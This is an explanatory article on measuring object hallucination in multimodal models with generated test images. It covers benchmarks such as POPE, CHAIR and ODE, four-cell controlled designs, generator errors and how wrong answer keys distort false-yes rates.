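# Generated images as controlled tests of hallucination and spurious correlation in multimodal models

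## What is being measured, and why photographs make it hard

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. One of their best-known errors is object hallucination, in which the model reports an object that is not in the image. Researchers first measured this error on photographs. More recently they have also measured it on images made to order with text-to-image generators, mainly because with photographs they can rarely tell what in the picture led the model to its wrong answer.

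Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a cup, but no computer mouse. A user asks whether there is a mouse in the picture, and the model answers yes. Keyboards and mice have a high co-occurrence, meaning they often appear together in images. The keyboard is therefore a spurious feature for this question, because it often accompanies the answer yes but does not make that answer true. A model that relied on the keyboard would be right about most desks but wrong about this one, and it might also miss a computer mouse lying on a lawn.

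*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more broadly, as any inconsistency between a model's output and either its input or established knowledge of the world. Under that definition, a model also hallucinates when it gets the colour of a clock wrong or mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Object hallucinations are the simplest to score, because an object is usually either in the image or not.

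The wrong yes about the mouse can have at least three causes. The model may see poorly and mistake the dark base of the monitor for a mouse. It may see well enough but rely on an association with the surroundings, so that a keyboard and a desk are enough for a yes. Or the question itself may prompt the error. "What colour is the mouse?" presupposes a mouse, and even a neutral yes/no question can get a yes from a model that tends to agree. This tendency was extreme in some early models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested a model named MultiModal-GPT on balanced sets of questions, half of them about absent objects, and in two of three test conditions it answered yes every time. Such a model would also say yes to objects unrelated to the scene, so its yes about the mouse is no evidence that it associates mice with keyboards.

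### How often current models get simple pictures wrong

The best models of late 2026 still fail on some pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, 316 of them with an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to get four closely related questions right four times each. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions and directions (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). Longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions and by 3 on vision questions.

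Expectation visibly contributes to a smaller share of the errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise instead of attending to the changed detail. That figure includes text-only riddles. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a purely visual example. A jagged speech bubble contains the letters "cirto", and four leading models all read "grito", Spanish for "shout", on each of three tries. The paper does not estimate how common such errors are.

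Neither exam measures how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their trial panel had failed it. Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had already mastered, leaving 2,876. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of these correctly within three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. The same model scored 96.8% on single tries in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Much of that gap must come from the choice of questions. The exams' categories also suggest that both contain far more questions about counting, position and lettering than about whether an everyday object is present.

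The causes are also somewhat uncertain. A language model assigned them by reading the wrong answers alongside the images, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but it would take an experiment to show whether the tested model would have answered correctly with some part of the picture removed.

### POPE and CHAIR

Most work on object hallucination builds on COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 everyday photographs. Annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each photograph, and researchers score a model's answers against these labels.

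POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, is the yes/no test that Li and colleagues introduced. For each photograph it asks "Is there a mouse in the image?" and similar questions, half about objects in the answer key and half about absent ones. It picks the absent objects in one of three ways:

- at random;
- by popularity, taking the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection;
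- by co-occurrence, taking the objects that most often accompany those in the photograph (Li and colleagues call this setting "adversarial").

Suppose the model answers yes to all three questions about objects present in the desk photograph, which are the keyboard, the monitor and the cup. If the absent objects are chosen at random, they might be a giraffe, a surfboard and a pizza. The model answers no to each and scores six out of six. If they are chosen by co-occurrence, they might be a mouse, a laptop and a book, and the model answers yes only to the mouse. Its accuracy is now 5/6, or 83%. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are right, is 3/4. Its recall, the share of present objects that it confirms, is 3/3. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86. The false-yes rate, the share of questions about absent objects that it answers yes to, is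 1/3.

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, dates from 2018 and scores free descriptions. It comes in two forms:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If the model writes "a keyboard and a mouse in front of a monitor, next to a cup", it mentions four objects, one of which is not in the photograph, so CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is 1/4. If it then describes a second photograph without error and mentions four more objects, CHAIR<sub>I</sub> over the two captions is 1/8 and CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is 1/2. A model that wrote only "a keyboard" for the desk photograph would score 0, the best possible score.

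CHAIR thus favors short captions, and its scores depend heavily on how the caption is requested. When Li and colleagues asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object; when they asked for "a brief description", 62.7% did. They present POPE as more stable because LLaVA's F1 score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of its question. This is weak evidence of stability, since LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of POPE's questions, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 66.7 whatever the wording. The false-yes rate makes such a model easy to identify, because it would be 100%.

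AMBER, a benchmark from 2023, combines the two formats and collects both descriptions and yes/no answers on one set of annotated photographs.

### The evidence from photographs

By 2023, studies had provided good evidence that hallucination correlates with co-occurrence. The models they tested are long obsolete, and the scores matter here only for the reasoning they supported.

Li and colleagues ran POPE on 500 COCO photographs with six questions each. InstructBLIP, the strongest of their five models, correctly said yes for about 94% of the objects that were present in every condition. It also wrongly said yes for 16% of absent objects chosen at random, 31% of popular ones and 45% of those that often appear with objects in the photograph, as calculated from the published accuracy and recall. In descriptions of photographs that contain a dining table, 56% to 66% of the objects that four models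 hallucinated were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. An even spread over COCO's categories would give about 13%. However, the ten most common kinds of object in COCO accounted for 42% to 55% of hallucinated objects across all photographs. Some of the link to dining tables may therefore reflect how common these objects are overall, since chairs and people appear often with or without a table.

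Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to put a number on co-occurrence for each description. Their CoScore for a description *s* is

$$\mathrm{CoScore}_s = \sum_{i=1}^{n_h} \; \sum_{\substack{j=1 \\ o_j \neq o_i}}^{n_h+n_r} \frac{|S(o_i) \cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)| + |S(o_j)|}$$

where *n<sub>h</sub>* is the number of hallucinated objects in the description, *n<sub>r</sub>* the number of real ones, and *S(o)* the set of all descriptions that mention object *o*. The formula pairs each hallucinated object with every other object in the description and adds up how often the two go together. If 100 descriptions mention a keyboard, 80 a mouse and 60 both, the pair contributes 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.33. Two objects that never appear apart contribute 0.5, the maximum.

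Zhou and colleagues had the model MiniGPT-4 describe 5,000 COCO photographs and report that descriptions with hallucinated objects tended to have higher co-occurrence scores than descriptions without. But the formula's outer sum covers only hallucinated objects, so as written it gives every description without them a score of zero. The comparison would come out this way even if co-occurrence had no influence. An informative comparison would apply the same sum to all the objects in both groups and allow for length, because a description that names more objects has more pairs to add up and more chances of an error.

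The repair method in the same paper provides better, though still modest, support for a role of co-occurrence. Zhou and colleagues trained a second model to correct descriptions, partly by showing it captions into which they had inserted objects likely to appear alongside those already mentioned. The share of MiniGPT-4's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 26.8% to 19.7% with the full method, but only to 22.6% without the co-occurrence training. However, the share of hallucinated objects among all objects mentioned was 4.9% with or without that training. The comparison also concerns what helps a corrector rather than what misled the original model.

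### Why photographs do not isolate the cause

Ideally, a test of whether the keyboard causes a model to wrongly say yes would compare two pictures that differ only in the keyboard. Collections of photographs rarely contain such a pair. Photographs with keyboards mostly show desks, along with indoor light, cables, cups and small dark objects that a model might mistake for a mouse, while photographs without keyboards show streets, beaches and kitchens. If a model says yes more often for the desks, the cause could be the keyboard, the room, the clutter or the look-alikes, and more photographs of the same kind do not reveal which.

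Sorting photographs carefully helps to some extent. Min, Kim and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, divided photographs into easy ones, ones where the object is small or partly hidden, and ones where it is absent but its usual companions are present. On questions about whether an object exists in a set of images, 29 models averaged 62.4% on the easy photographs, 51.5% on the hard-to-see objects and 51.9% with the misleading companions. Poor perception and misleading surroundings thus seem to lower accuracy by about the same amount, though the sorting may not fully separate the two causes. The team found some of the misleading photographs with a program that rates how well an image matches a text. It picked images that scored high for an object they did not contain, and these may well include objects that simply look like the missing one.

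Suitable photographs are also scarce. A test of the association between keyboards and mice needs photographs of keyboards without mice, preferably in places where people would expect neither. The stronger an association is in the world, the fewer photographs break it, so researchers run short of material for the pairs that interest them most.

Missing labels in the answer key can also make a model appear to hallucinate by association. COCO's annotators missed some objects, so Min and colleagues used a re-annotated version. If a mouse is half hidden behind a cup and the key omits it, a model that correctly reports the mouse is marked wrong. An overlooked mouse is much more likely on a desk than on a beach, so these false errors are concentrated among objects that often appear together. Another test by Li and colleagues shows how much the key matters. When they replaced the human labels on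 COCO photographs with those of an automatic segmentation tool, which divides images more finely, MiniGPT-4's F1 score on the co-occurrence questions dropped from 71.4 to 62.7.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of test images or their answers in a model's training data. COCO has been public since 2014, and Li and colleagues point out that developers built most of the instruction data for the 2023 models on it. Those models were then tested on COCO photographs. A model may do well on a photograph because that photograph was in its training data. It may also have learned its associations from the same collection that supplies the co-occurrence counts, in which case the results could differ on pictures from elsewhere.

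### Images made to order

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion produces an image from a written description. During training, its developers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, and the generator learns to remove the noise using the captions as a guide. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, each bringing the picture closer to the description. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so the same description, seed and settings produce the same image. Changing only the seed produces a different image for the same description.

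Generated images avoid several of these obstacles. A researcher can ask for a desk with a keyboard and no mouse, and for the same desk with neither, and make a hundred of each with different seeds. Generating a keyboard on a lawn takes no more effort than generating one in an office. The images are new, so no model has trained on them, at least until someone publishes the set. General benchmarks have also begun to use generated images. Most of the image questions in *Humanity's First Exam* use pictures from Google's Gemini, alongside diagrams, screenshots and photographs.

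Using generated images introduces a new source of error. Image generators also hallucinate, in the broad sense of the word, and Chen and colleagues show one that drew pears when the description asked for peaches. Generators also learn from pictures in which keyboards and mice appear together, so a generator prompted for a desk with a keyboard and no mouse may well include the mouse.

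## From a list of objects to a checked test image

To test whether a keyboard leads a model to report a mouse that is not there, a researcher needs four kinds of image: one with both objects, one with only the keyboard, one with only the mouse, and one with neither.

| | No mouse | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| **No keyboard** | desk, monitor, cup | desk, monitor, cup, mouse |
| **Keyboard** | desk, monitor, cup, keyboard | desk, monitor, cup, keyboard, mouse |

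Suppose the researcher generates 100 images of each kind and asks about all 400, "Is there a computer mouse in the picture?" The context effect is the difference between the false-yes rates with and without the keyboard:

$$\text{context effect} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{context, no object}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no context, no object})$$

If the model answers yes for 30 of the 100 images of desks with a keyboard but no mouse, and for 5 of the 100 with neither, the effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about ±0.10. Detecting an effect of 0.03 reliably would take roughly a thousand images of each kind.

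The formula does not use the images with a mouse, but without them a model that always says no would look perfect. The scores reported in *ODE* (Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) suggest that AMBER's questions about whether an object exists have this weakness. Each model's overall accuracy equals its rate of correct noes, and no model ever gave a wrong no, so the right answer to every question must be no. A model that always said no would therefore have scored 100%. CogVLM scored 20.9% and MiniGPT-4 scored 96.9%, even though 70.2% of MiniGPT-4's descriptions on the same benchmark contained a hallucination.

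Four invented models illustrate how the cells work together. The numbers are shares of yes answers.

| Model | Keyboard, no mouse | Neither | Keyboard and mouse | Mouse only | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the keyboard | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relies on the mouse | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

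The first model also detects real mice more often when a keyboard is nearby (0.97 against 0.80). The tendency that makes it report nonexistent mice on desks also makes it miss real ones elsewhere. When a keyboard raises the yes rate whether or not a mouse is present, it probably biases the model toward saying yes in general. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes this pattern in LLaVA, which tended to say yes about concepts that often appear together in captions, regardless of the correct answer.

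The choice of images without the context also affects what the test measures. An image of a desk without a keyboard isolates the effect of the keyboard, whereas an image of a lawn tests the effect of the whole office, including its light, furniture and clutter. A large effect in the lawn comparison therefore can't be attributed to the keyboard in particular.

### Making the images

ODE is a method for generating hallucination tests. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to build STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated scenes that tests whether vision models recognise objects in unusual combinations. Both projects start from a list of objects and a record of how often each pair appears together. Tu and colleagues took ODE's objects from AMBER, which covers 337, and Gairola and colleagues used COCO's 80 categories. Both teams then chose pairs ranging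 from objects that very often appear together to objects that never do. Photographs could not have supplied the whole range, because 49.1% of the possible pairs of COCO categories never appear together in COCO's validation set.

Each list of objects is then turned into a prompt. ODE fills a short template with two objects and their attributes, as in "a panda and a messy bookshelf". For most of STRANGE-Bench, a small language model planned where each object should go, then wrote a caption of 30 to 70 words that had to name every object with its position and ask for a wide, uncluttered shot. Gairola and colleagues also described each category by hand. They described the mouse as "a computer mouse peripheral device with scroll wheel and cable", which makes the generator less likely to draw a rodent.

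Ambiguous words are a hazard because one word in a prompt can change how the model interprets another. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, examined 15,950 pairs of items from prompts and found that one item had altered the encoding of the other in about 11% of them. Much of this influence is ordinary use of context, but it can change the picture. "A pool by a table" produced a pool table, and a zebra near a bus station became a zebra crossing.

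In a controlled comparison, the prompts should differ only in their objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore gave the language model the same wording about the setting for usual and unusual combinations. Even so, 6% to 16% of the captions for unusual combinations mentioned an unusual context, while none of the captions for usual combinations did. The two groups of captions therefore also differed slightly in setting.

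Many generators also accept a negative prompt, a second text that describes what to keep out of the picture. At each step of removing noise, the generator makes one prediction from the main prompt and one from the negative prompt, and moves the picture towards the first and away from the second. Tu and colleagues used negative prompts such as "bad anatomy" and "mutated" to improve quality. Gairola and colleagues used them to avoid cropping, clutter and duplicates. A researcher could also put "computer mouse" in the negative prompt, which keeps the term out of the main prompt, but the generated desk might still have a mouse on it.

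Since no prompt works every time, researchers generate several images from each with different seeds. In STRANGE-Bench, a segmentation program found 89.5% of the requested objects in the first image and 95.9% within three attempts. For the four-cell design, using the same seed for all four prompts also helps make the desks look alike. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used the same seed for pairs of prompts that differed in a negation, and the two images had an average similarity of 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1. Some of that similarity arose because the generators often failed to remove the negated concept. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image do not let users set the seed.

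An object detector then filters out images with the wrong contents. ODE's filter drops an image if the detector's confidence in a requested object is below 0.65, which catches a missing keyboard but not an extra mouse. To catch extra objects, Gairola and colleagues ran Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in words, over all 80 COCO categories. They discarded any image in which it detected an extra or duplicate object. The filter kept 85.0% of the images that were supposed to show a single object, 75.5% of those with two and 46.5% of those with six. A second check with two other programs removed more. The team planned 12,375 scenes and generated 20,324 images to produce them. Of those scenes, 6,571 passed every check, and the team then cut these to 5,523 to make the comparison groups equal in size.

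People can also check the images or write the answer key themselves. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a person wrote a question and answer for each generated image in the benchmark VHTest, and discarded any image that allowed no question with a clear answer. Because the answer came from the image rather than the prompt, an object the prompt hadn't requested, such as a mouse, was unlikely to make the answer wrong. The 1,200 questions took about 300 hours of human work, or 15 minutes each. Other teams audit their images once the set is complete. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated audit of Ghost-100, a set of 800 images with missing or unreadable targets, which confirmed that 717 met their design.

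The questions usually come from templates. ODE uses "Is there a {object} in the picture?" for present and absent objects, similar templates for attributes, and "Please describe this image." for free descriptions. It picks the absent objects by their co-occurrence with those in the image. On yes/no questions, it calculates precision and recall only for those whose correct answer is no, and accuracy for all of them. It includes accuracy to penalise a model that always answers no. Reporting the yes rate in each of the four cells would reveal such a model more clearly by showing where the errors occur.

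### Prompts that the generator rewrites

Some generators change the researcher's prompt before using it. DALL-E 3, for example, automatically rewrites prompts to add detail, as Huang, Guo and colleagues point out. This usually improves the picture but removes much of the control that the four-cell design needs. The prompts "a desk with a monitor and a keyboard" and "a desk with a monitor" differ by one object. After rewriting, the first might describe a programmer's office at night and the second a sunlit study, and either might now include a mouse. Using the same seed for both then helps little, because the descriptions differ in far more than the keyboard.

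Researchers often cannot see how a generator rewrote their prompt. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial generators. Ideogram 3 returns its rewritten prompt, but GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana do not.

Rewriting a prompt can also help keep an object out of an image, if the rewriter deletes the object's name. Huang, Kim and colleagues gave rewritten prompts to five open generators, whose weights anyone can download. With Ideogram's rewrites, at most 11% of the images still contained an object that the original prompt had ruled out. The rewriter for Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, tended to keep the name and state the exclusion. With its rewrites, the share of Qwen-Image's images that contained an excluded object rose from 64% to 81%.

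One solution is to turn off automatic rewriting, expand the prompts under fixed rules and publish the expanded prompts. For example, *Lens*, a 2026 paper on training image generators, has a language model preserve every requested object, count, colour and position, and forbids it to add any object of a kind that the test checks.

### Where generators depart from the prompt

The GenEval benchmark (2023) measures several common faults by giving a generator short prompts, such as "a photo of three apples", and checking the images with a detector. The table shows the share of images that passed. The first four rows come from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) and the last from *LLaDA-Image* (2026).

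| Generator | Two objects present | Correct count | Colours on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 89% | 73% | 47% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 81% | 79% | 47% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92% | 85% | 61% |
| Qwen-Image | 92% | 89% | 77% |
| LLaDA-Image | 98% | 53% | 84% |

Generators are now fairly good at including two requested objects, whereas Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so in only 51% of images. They are less dependable on counts and colours, and a generator can be excellent at one skill and poor at another, as LLaDA-Image is. However, the table probably overstates the faults, because GenEval's detector is old and rejects many correct images. An audit in *EPIC* (2026) found that 35 of 41 images rejected for showing the wrong number of objects were correct, as were all 16 rejected for lacking one of two objects.

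GenEval does not measure the fault that matters most for object hallucination, the addition of unrequested objects that often accompany the requested ones. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of a horse that comes with a rider and a bowl of apples that also contains oranges. Such additions suggest that generators have co-occurrence biases of their own, and *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) supports this. A prompt for a duck almost always produced water too, and one for a woman writing with a dart still put a pen in her hand. The generator's internal weights linked the word "dragon" to the areas of the picture with flames, even when the prompt did not mention fire.

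The same bias can also make a generator leave out one of two objects that seldom go together. *DOS* (2025) compared pairs of objects that typically have similar backgrounds with pairs that do not. Generators often failed on the second kind, which appeared together in captions significantly less often. This is a correlation, and such pairs may also be harder to fit into one scene. Whatever the cause, in a test that compares common with rare pairs, the images will tend to include unrequested objects for common pairs and omit requested ones for rare pairs.

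It is less certain how often generators add objects that the prompt doesn't mention. Huang, Kim and colleagues replaced the name of an object in each prompt with a blank and counted how often the object appeared anyway. It appeared in at most 9% of images for any generator and type of prompt, and in under 5% for the open generators. Many of these objects have no particular connection to the scene, such as a horse in a bathroom, so the rate could easily be higher for objects that usually appear together, such as a mouse and a keyboard.

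Mentioning the object in order to exclude it is usually worse. When prompts ended in phrases like "no horse anywhere in the scene", the excluded object still appeared in 34% to 64% of images from the open generators and in up to 12% of those from the commercial ones. Gautam and colleagues tested prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" on two open generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and people saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the images. That figure also covers prompts that exclude properties and relations, such as "an uncovered fish tank", so it is not the rate for objects alone.

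Properties seem especially hard to exclude. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generator set-ups. They got a requested colour right in 85.0% of images, but when the prompt ruled a colour out, as in "a non-red cup", they succeeded in only 31.3%.

Part of the reason may be attention, the weight that a generator gives to each word while it forms the image. Huang, Kim and colleagues measured attention in three open generators. When a prompt mentioned an object without requesting it, the object's name received 83% to 90% as much attention as when the prompt requested it. Words such as "no" received less attention than ordinary words. The safest prompt for a desk without a mouse therefore lists the other objects and leaves out the word "mouse".

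### What a wrong answer key does to the score

Consider only the images that should not contain a mouse. Let *e* be the key error rate, here the share of these images that contain one anyway. Let *h* be the model's true false-yes rate, and *s* the rate at which it says yes when a mouse is present. The model says yes to a share *h* of the correct images and to a share *s* of the faulty ones. The key counts both as false:

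$$\text{observed false-yes rate} = (1-e)\,h + e\,s$$

With invented values of *h* = 0.05, *s* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.10, the observed rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14, almost three times the true rate. About two thirds of the apparent hallucinations are correct reports of mice that are actually in the images.

This distortion matters more as models improve. The formula can also be written as *h* + *e*(*s* − *h*). A model that recognizes objects better has a higher *s* and a lower *h*, which increases the second term, the part that comes from the key. A perfect model would have *h* = 0 and *s* = 1, so its observed false-yes rate would be exactly *e*. For a very good model, the test mostly measures the image generator's errors.

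One might hope that the error cancels out when a researcher compares two groups of images. It does so only if *e* is about the same in both. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the generator adds the uninvited object in 15% of images for common pairs and 1% for rare ones, while the model has the same *h* and *s* as before for both:

- common pairs: 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.185
- rare pairs: 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059

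The model appears to hallucinate three times as often when objects usually go together, but it responds to both groups in the same way. The whole difference of 0.126 comes from the generator's association between the objects. The same numbers would produce a false context effect in the four-cell design if the generator added unrequested computer mice to 15% of the desks with a keyboard and 1% of those without.

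Measurements on STRANGE-Bench give some idea of realistic values. Human raters examined 330 scenes from an early version, after the Grounding DINO filter but before the second check. They found an unlabelled object in 5.5% of them, compared with 2.0% of COCO photographs. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same instructions, found one in 13.3% and 7.0%. These rates cover any unlabelled object, so the rate for a mouse alone would be lower, and 0.15 would be high for filtered images. The gap between common and rare pairs may also be smaller than in the example. When typical and atypical scenes had the same number of objects, the raters' pass rates for the two groups differed by at most 7.8 points. Neither group passed consistently more often across the four criteria, which also covered realism and labelling.

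If a researcher knows *e* and *s*, solving the formula for *h* gives a corrected rate:

$$h = \frac{\text{observed rate} - e\,s}{1-e}$$

In the first example this is (0.14 − 0.095) / 0.90 = 0.05, as it should be. But the correction requires a precise estimate of *e*. If people inspect 200 images and find a mouse in 20, the true key error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%, and the corrected false-yes rate would then range from about 9% down to 1%. *s* is also uncertain. A mouse that nobody requested may be small and partly hidden, and the model would then notice it less often than the prominent mice in the images that should contain one.

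Missing objects cause the opposite error. If a model answers yes for 95% of images with a mouse and 5% of images without one, and 10% of the images that should show a mouse lack one, the observed yes rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86 instead of 0.95. The model then appears to overlook more mice than it does.

### The case for and against detector filters

A detector can apply the same rule to twenty thousand images with little effort, and its results can agree well with people's judgments. Elfatairy and colleagues compared their detector-based check with the majority verdict of three people on 600 images. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 between a single person and the majority of the other two.

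An alternative to detectors is to ask a multimodal model what the image contains. Of eight such models in the same comparison, only Qwen3-VL-32B did better than the detectors, scoring 0.74. All eight agreed less with people, by as much as 0.19, when a question contained a negation, such as whether a bench is "non-wooden" rather than "wooden". Checking images with one multimodal model in order to test another also risks putting the errors being studied into the answer key.

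A check can agree well with people overall and still leave many answer keys wrong. People rejected about one in five of the images that Elfatairy and colleagues' check accepted. The prompts in that study include attributes and relations, which are harder to verify than the presence of a keyboard, but even an error rate of a few percent in the keys matters, as the example above shows. Kaplan and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-72B to check whether items were present, and it matched human judgments in 93% of cases in one experiment and 81% in another.

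Some automatic checks may be almost useless for finding excluded objects. Gautam and colleagues scored images with CLIP, which rates how well an image matches a text, and with Grounding DINO, an object detector. They compared images whose prompt requested a thing with images whose prompt ruled it out. The average scores for that thing differed by at most 0.004 with CLIP and 0.011 with Grounding DINO, while a question-answering model gave differences of 0.09 to 0.16. People still saw the excluded thing in most of the images, so a large difference was not to be expected, but CLIP and Grounding DINO seem to have missed most of the difference that existed.

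The more serious objection is that detectors can share the bias of the model under test. On COCO photographs, Gairola and colleagues found that Grounding DINO scored 6.3 points lower when objects appeared with unusual companions than with usual ones. The gap was about 4 points on STRANGE-Bench scenes with two or more companions, even though the same detector had helped select those scenes. A classifier trained on COCO recognised 98% of objects that stood alone but only 67% of those next to things that never accompany them in COCO. People's recognition of the same objects fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%, so the objects were clearly visible.

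Suppose a detector tends to report a mouse beside any keyboard. When it checks desks that should have no mouse, it discards images with an ambiguous dark shape near the keyboard. The model under test is most likely to give a false yes on these images, so the measured context effect will be too small. The same detector may miss a real mouse on a lawn. If the image was supposed to contain a mouse, the filter discards a difficult case, and the model appears better at finding mice on lawns than it is. If the image was not supposed to contain one, it stays in the test and raises the measured false-yes rate for lawns.

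The danger is greatest when the filter and the tested model share a component. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* reports that CLIP's accuracy also depends on how often concepts appear together in its training captions. LLaVA uses CLIP to process images, so a CLIP-based filter could remove many of the images on which LLaVA would fail.

The second check for STRANGE-Bench counted an object as unrequested only if two detection programs agreed. This reduces false alarms, but an unrequested object stays in the image if either program misses it. Human labels on a random sample from each cell would give each cell its own key error rate. The sample should include rejected images. Gairola and colleagues' raters saw only scenes that had passed the first filter, so their ratings cannot show which good images the filter removed.

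## Varying how often two objects are seen together

If models hallucinate by association, their errors should depend on how often the objects in a picture appear together. ODE varies this frequency directly. For its final version, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, Tu and colleagues combined AMBER's 337 objects into 808 images and wrote 8,786 test items about them.

### The graph and the four kinds of pair

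ODE stores its material in a weighted graph. The nodes are objects such as a dog or a frisbee, settings such as grass or sky, and attributes such as "messy". A link joins two nodes that appear together at least once in the source data, and its weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times they do. ODE then chooses pairs by four rules:

- Standard takes the pairs with the highest weight, $\arg\max_{i \neq j} w_{ij}$.
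- Long-tail takes the linked pairs with the lowest weight, $\arg\min_{i \neq j,\; w_{ij} > 0} w_{ij}$.
- Random draws any two nodes, $(i,j) \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\{i \neq j\}$.
- Fictional draws two nodes that have no link, $(i,j) \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\{i \neq j,\; w_{ij} = 0\}$.

Random and Fictional pairs probably overlap a great deal. The 337 objects can form 56,616 pairs, but AMBER has only 1,004 photographs. Even if every photograph had ten labelled objects, the collection would contain only 45,180 pairings, many of them repeats. If the weights come from these photographs, as the objects do, most pairs have no link and a Random pair will usually be Fictional too. A Fictional pair is one that the source data never shows together, so it may still be possible in real life.

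Suppose that the pair dog and frisbee has one of the highest weights, so the Standard rule selects it. ODE writes a prompt such as "a picture of a dog and a frisbee", with or without attributes, and FLUX generates the image. If the detector finds the frisbee with a confidence of 0.58, below the threshold of 0.65, ODE discards the image. If the image passes, the model under test has to describe it and answer questions about it. The correct answer to "Is there a dog in the picture?" is yes. Because people often appear with dogs and frisbees, ODE might also ask "Is there a person in the picture?", to which the correct answer is no. Other questions concern attributes, such as the dog's colour or what it is doing.

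### Scores for the answer no

ODE calculates precision and recall for a model's no answers, while POPE calculates them for its yes answers. In ODE, recall is the share of questions about absent objects to which the model correctly says no, so it equals 100% minus the false-yes rate. Precision is the share of the model's no answers that are correct. If a model says no to 12 of 20 absent objects and to 1 of 10 present ones, its recall is 12/20, or 60%, its precision is 12/13, or 92%, and its F1 score is 73.

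The published scores also show how many questions concern absent objects. Let *a* be that share, *R* the recall, *P* the precision and *S* the share of present objects that the model confirms. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = aR + (1-a)S \qquad P = \frac{aR}{aR + (1-a)(1-S)}$$

For LLaVA-1.5 on Standard pairs, accuracy is 69.5%, precision 97.8% and recall 55.4%, which gives *a* = 0.67 and *S* = 0.98. Most other models' scores also give an *a* of about two thirds. A model that always answered no would therefore have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 80, higher than any of the eight tested models on Standard pairs.

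| F1 on existence questions | Standard | Long-tail | Random | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 23.5 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| CogVLM | 41.5 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 67.4 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.7 | 47.4 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 77.7 | 71.8 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Cambrian | 79.6 | 71.6 | 84.9 | 83.2 |

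### Do rare pairs cause more errors?

On existence questions, six of the eight models have a higher F1 score on Fictional pairs than on Standard ones, and five have a higher score on Random pairs. These results mostly contradict the statement in Tu and colleagues' supplement that Fictional and Random pairs "cause sharp performance declines", which they attribute to models' reliance on memorized correlations. All eight models do worst on Long-tail pairs. Tu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to generalize to sparse data, but every model does better on Fictional pairs, which are rarer still.

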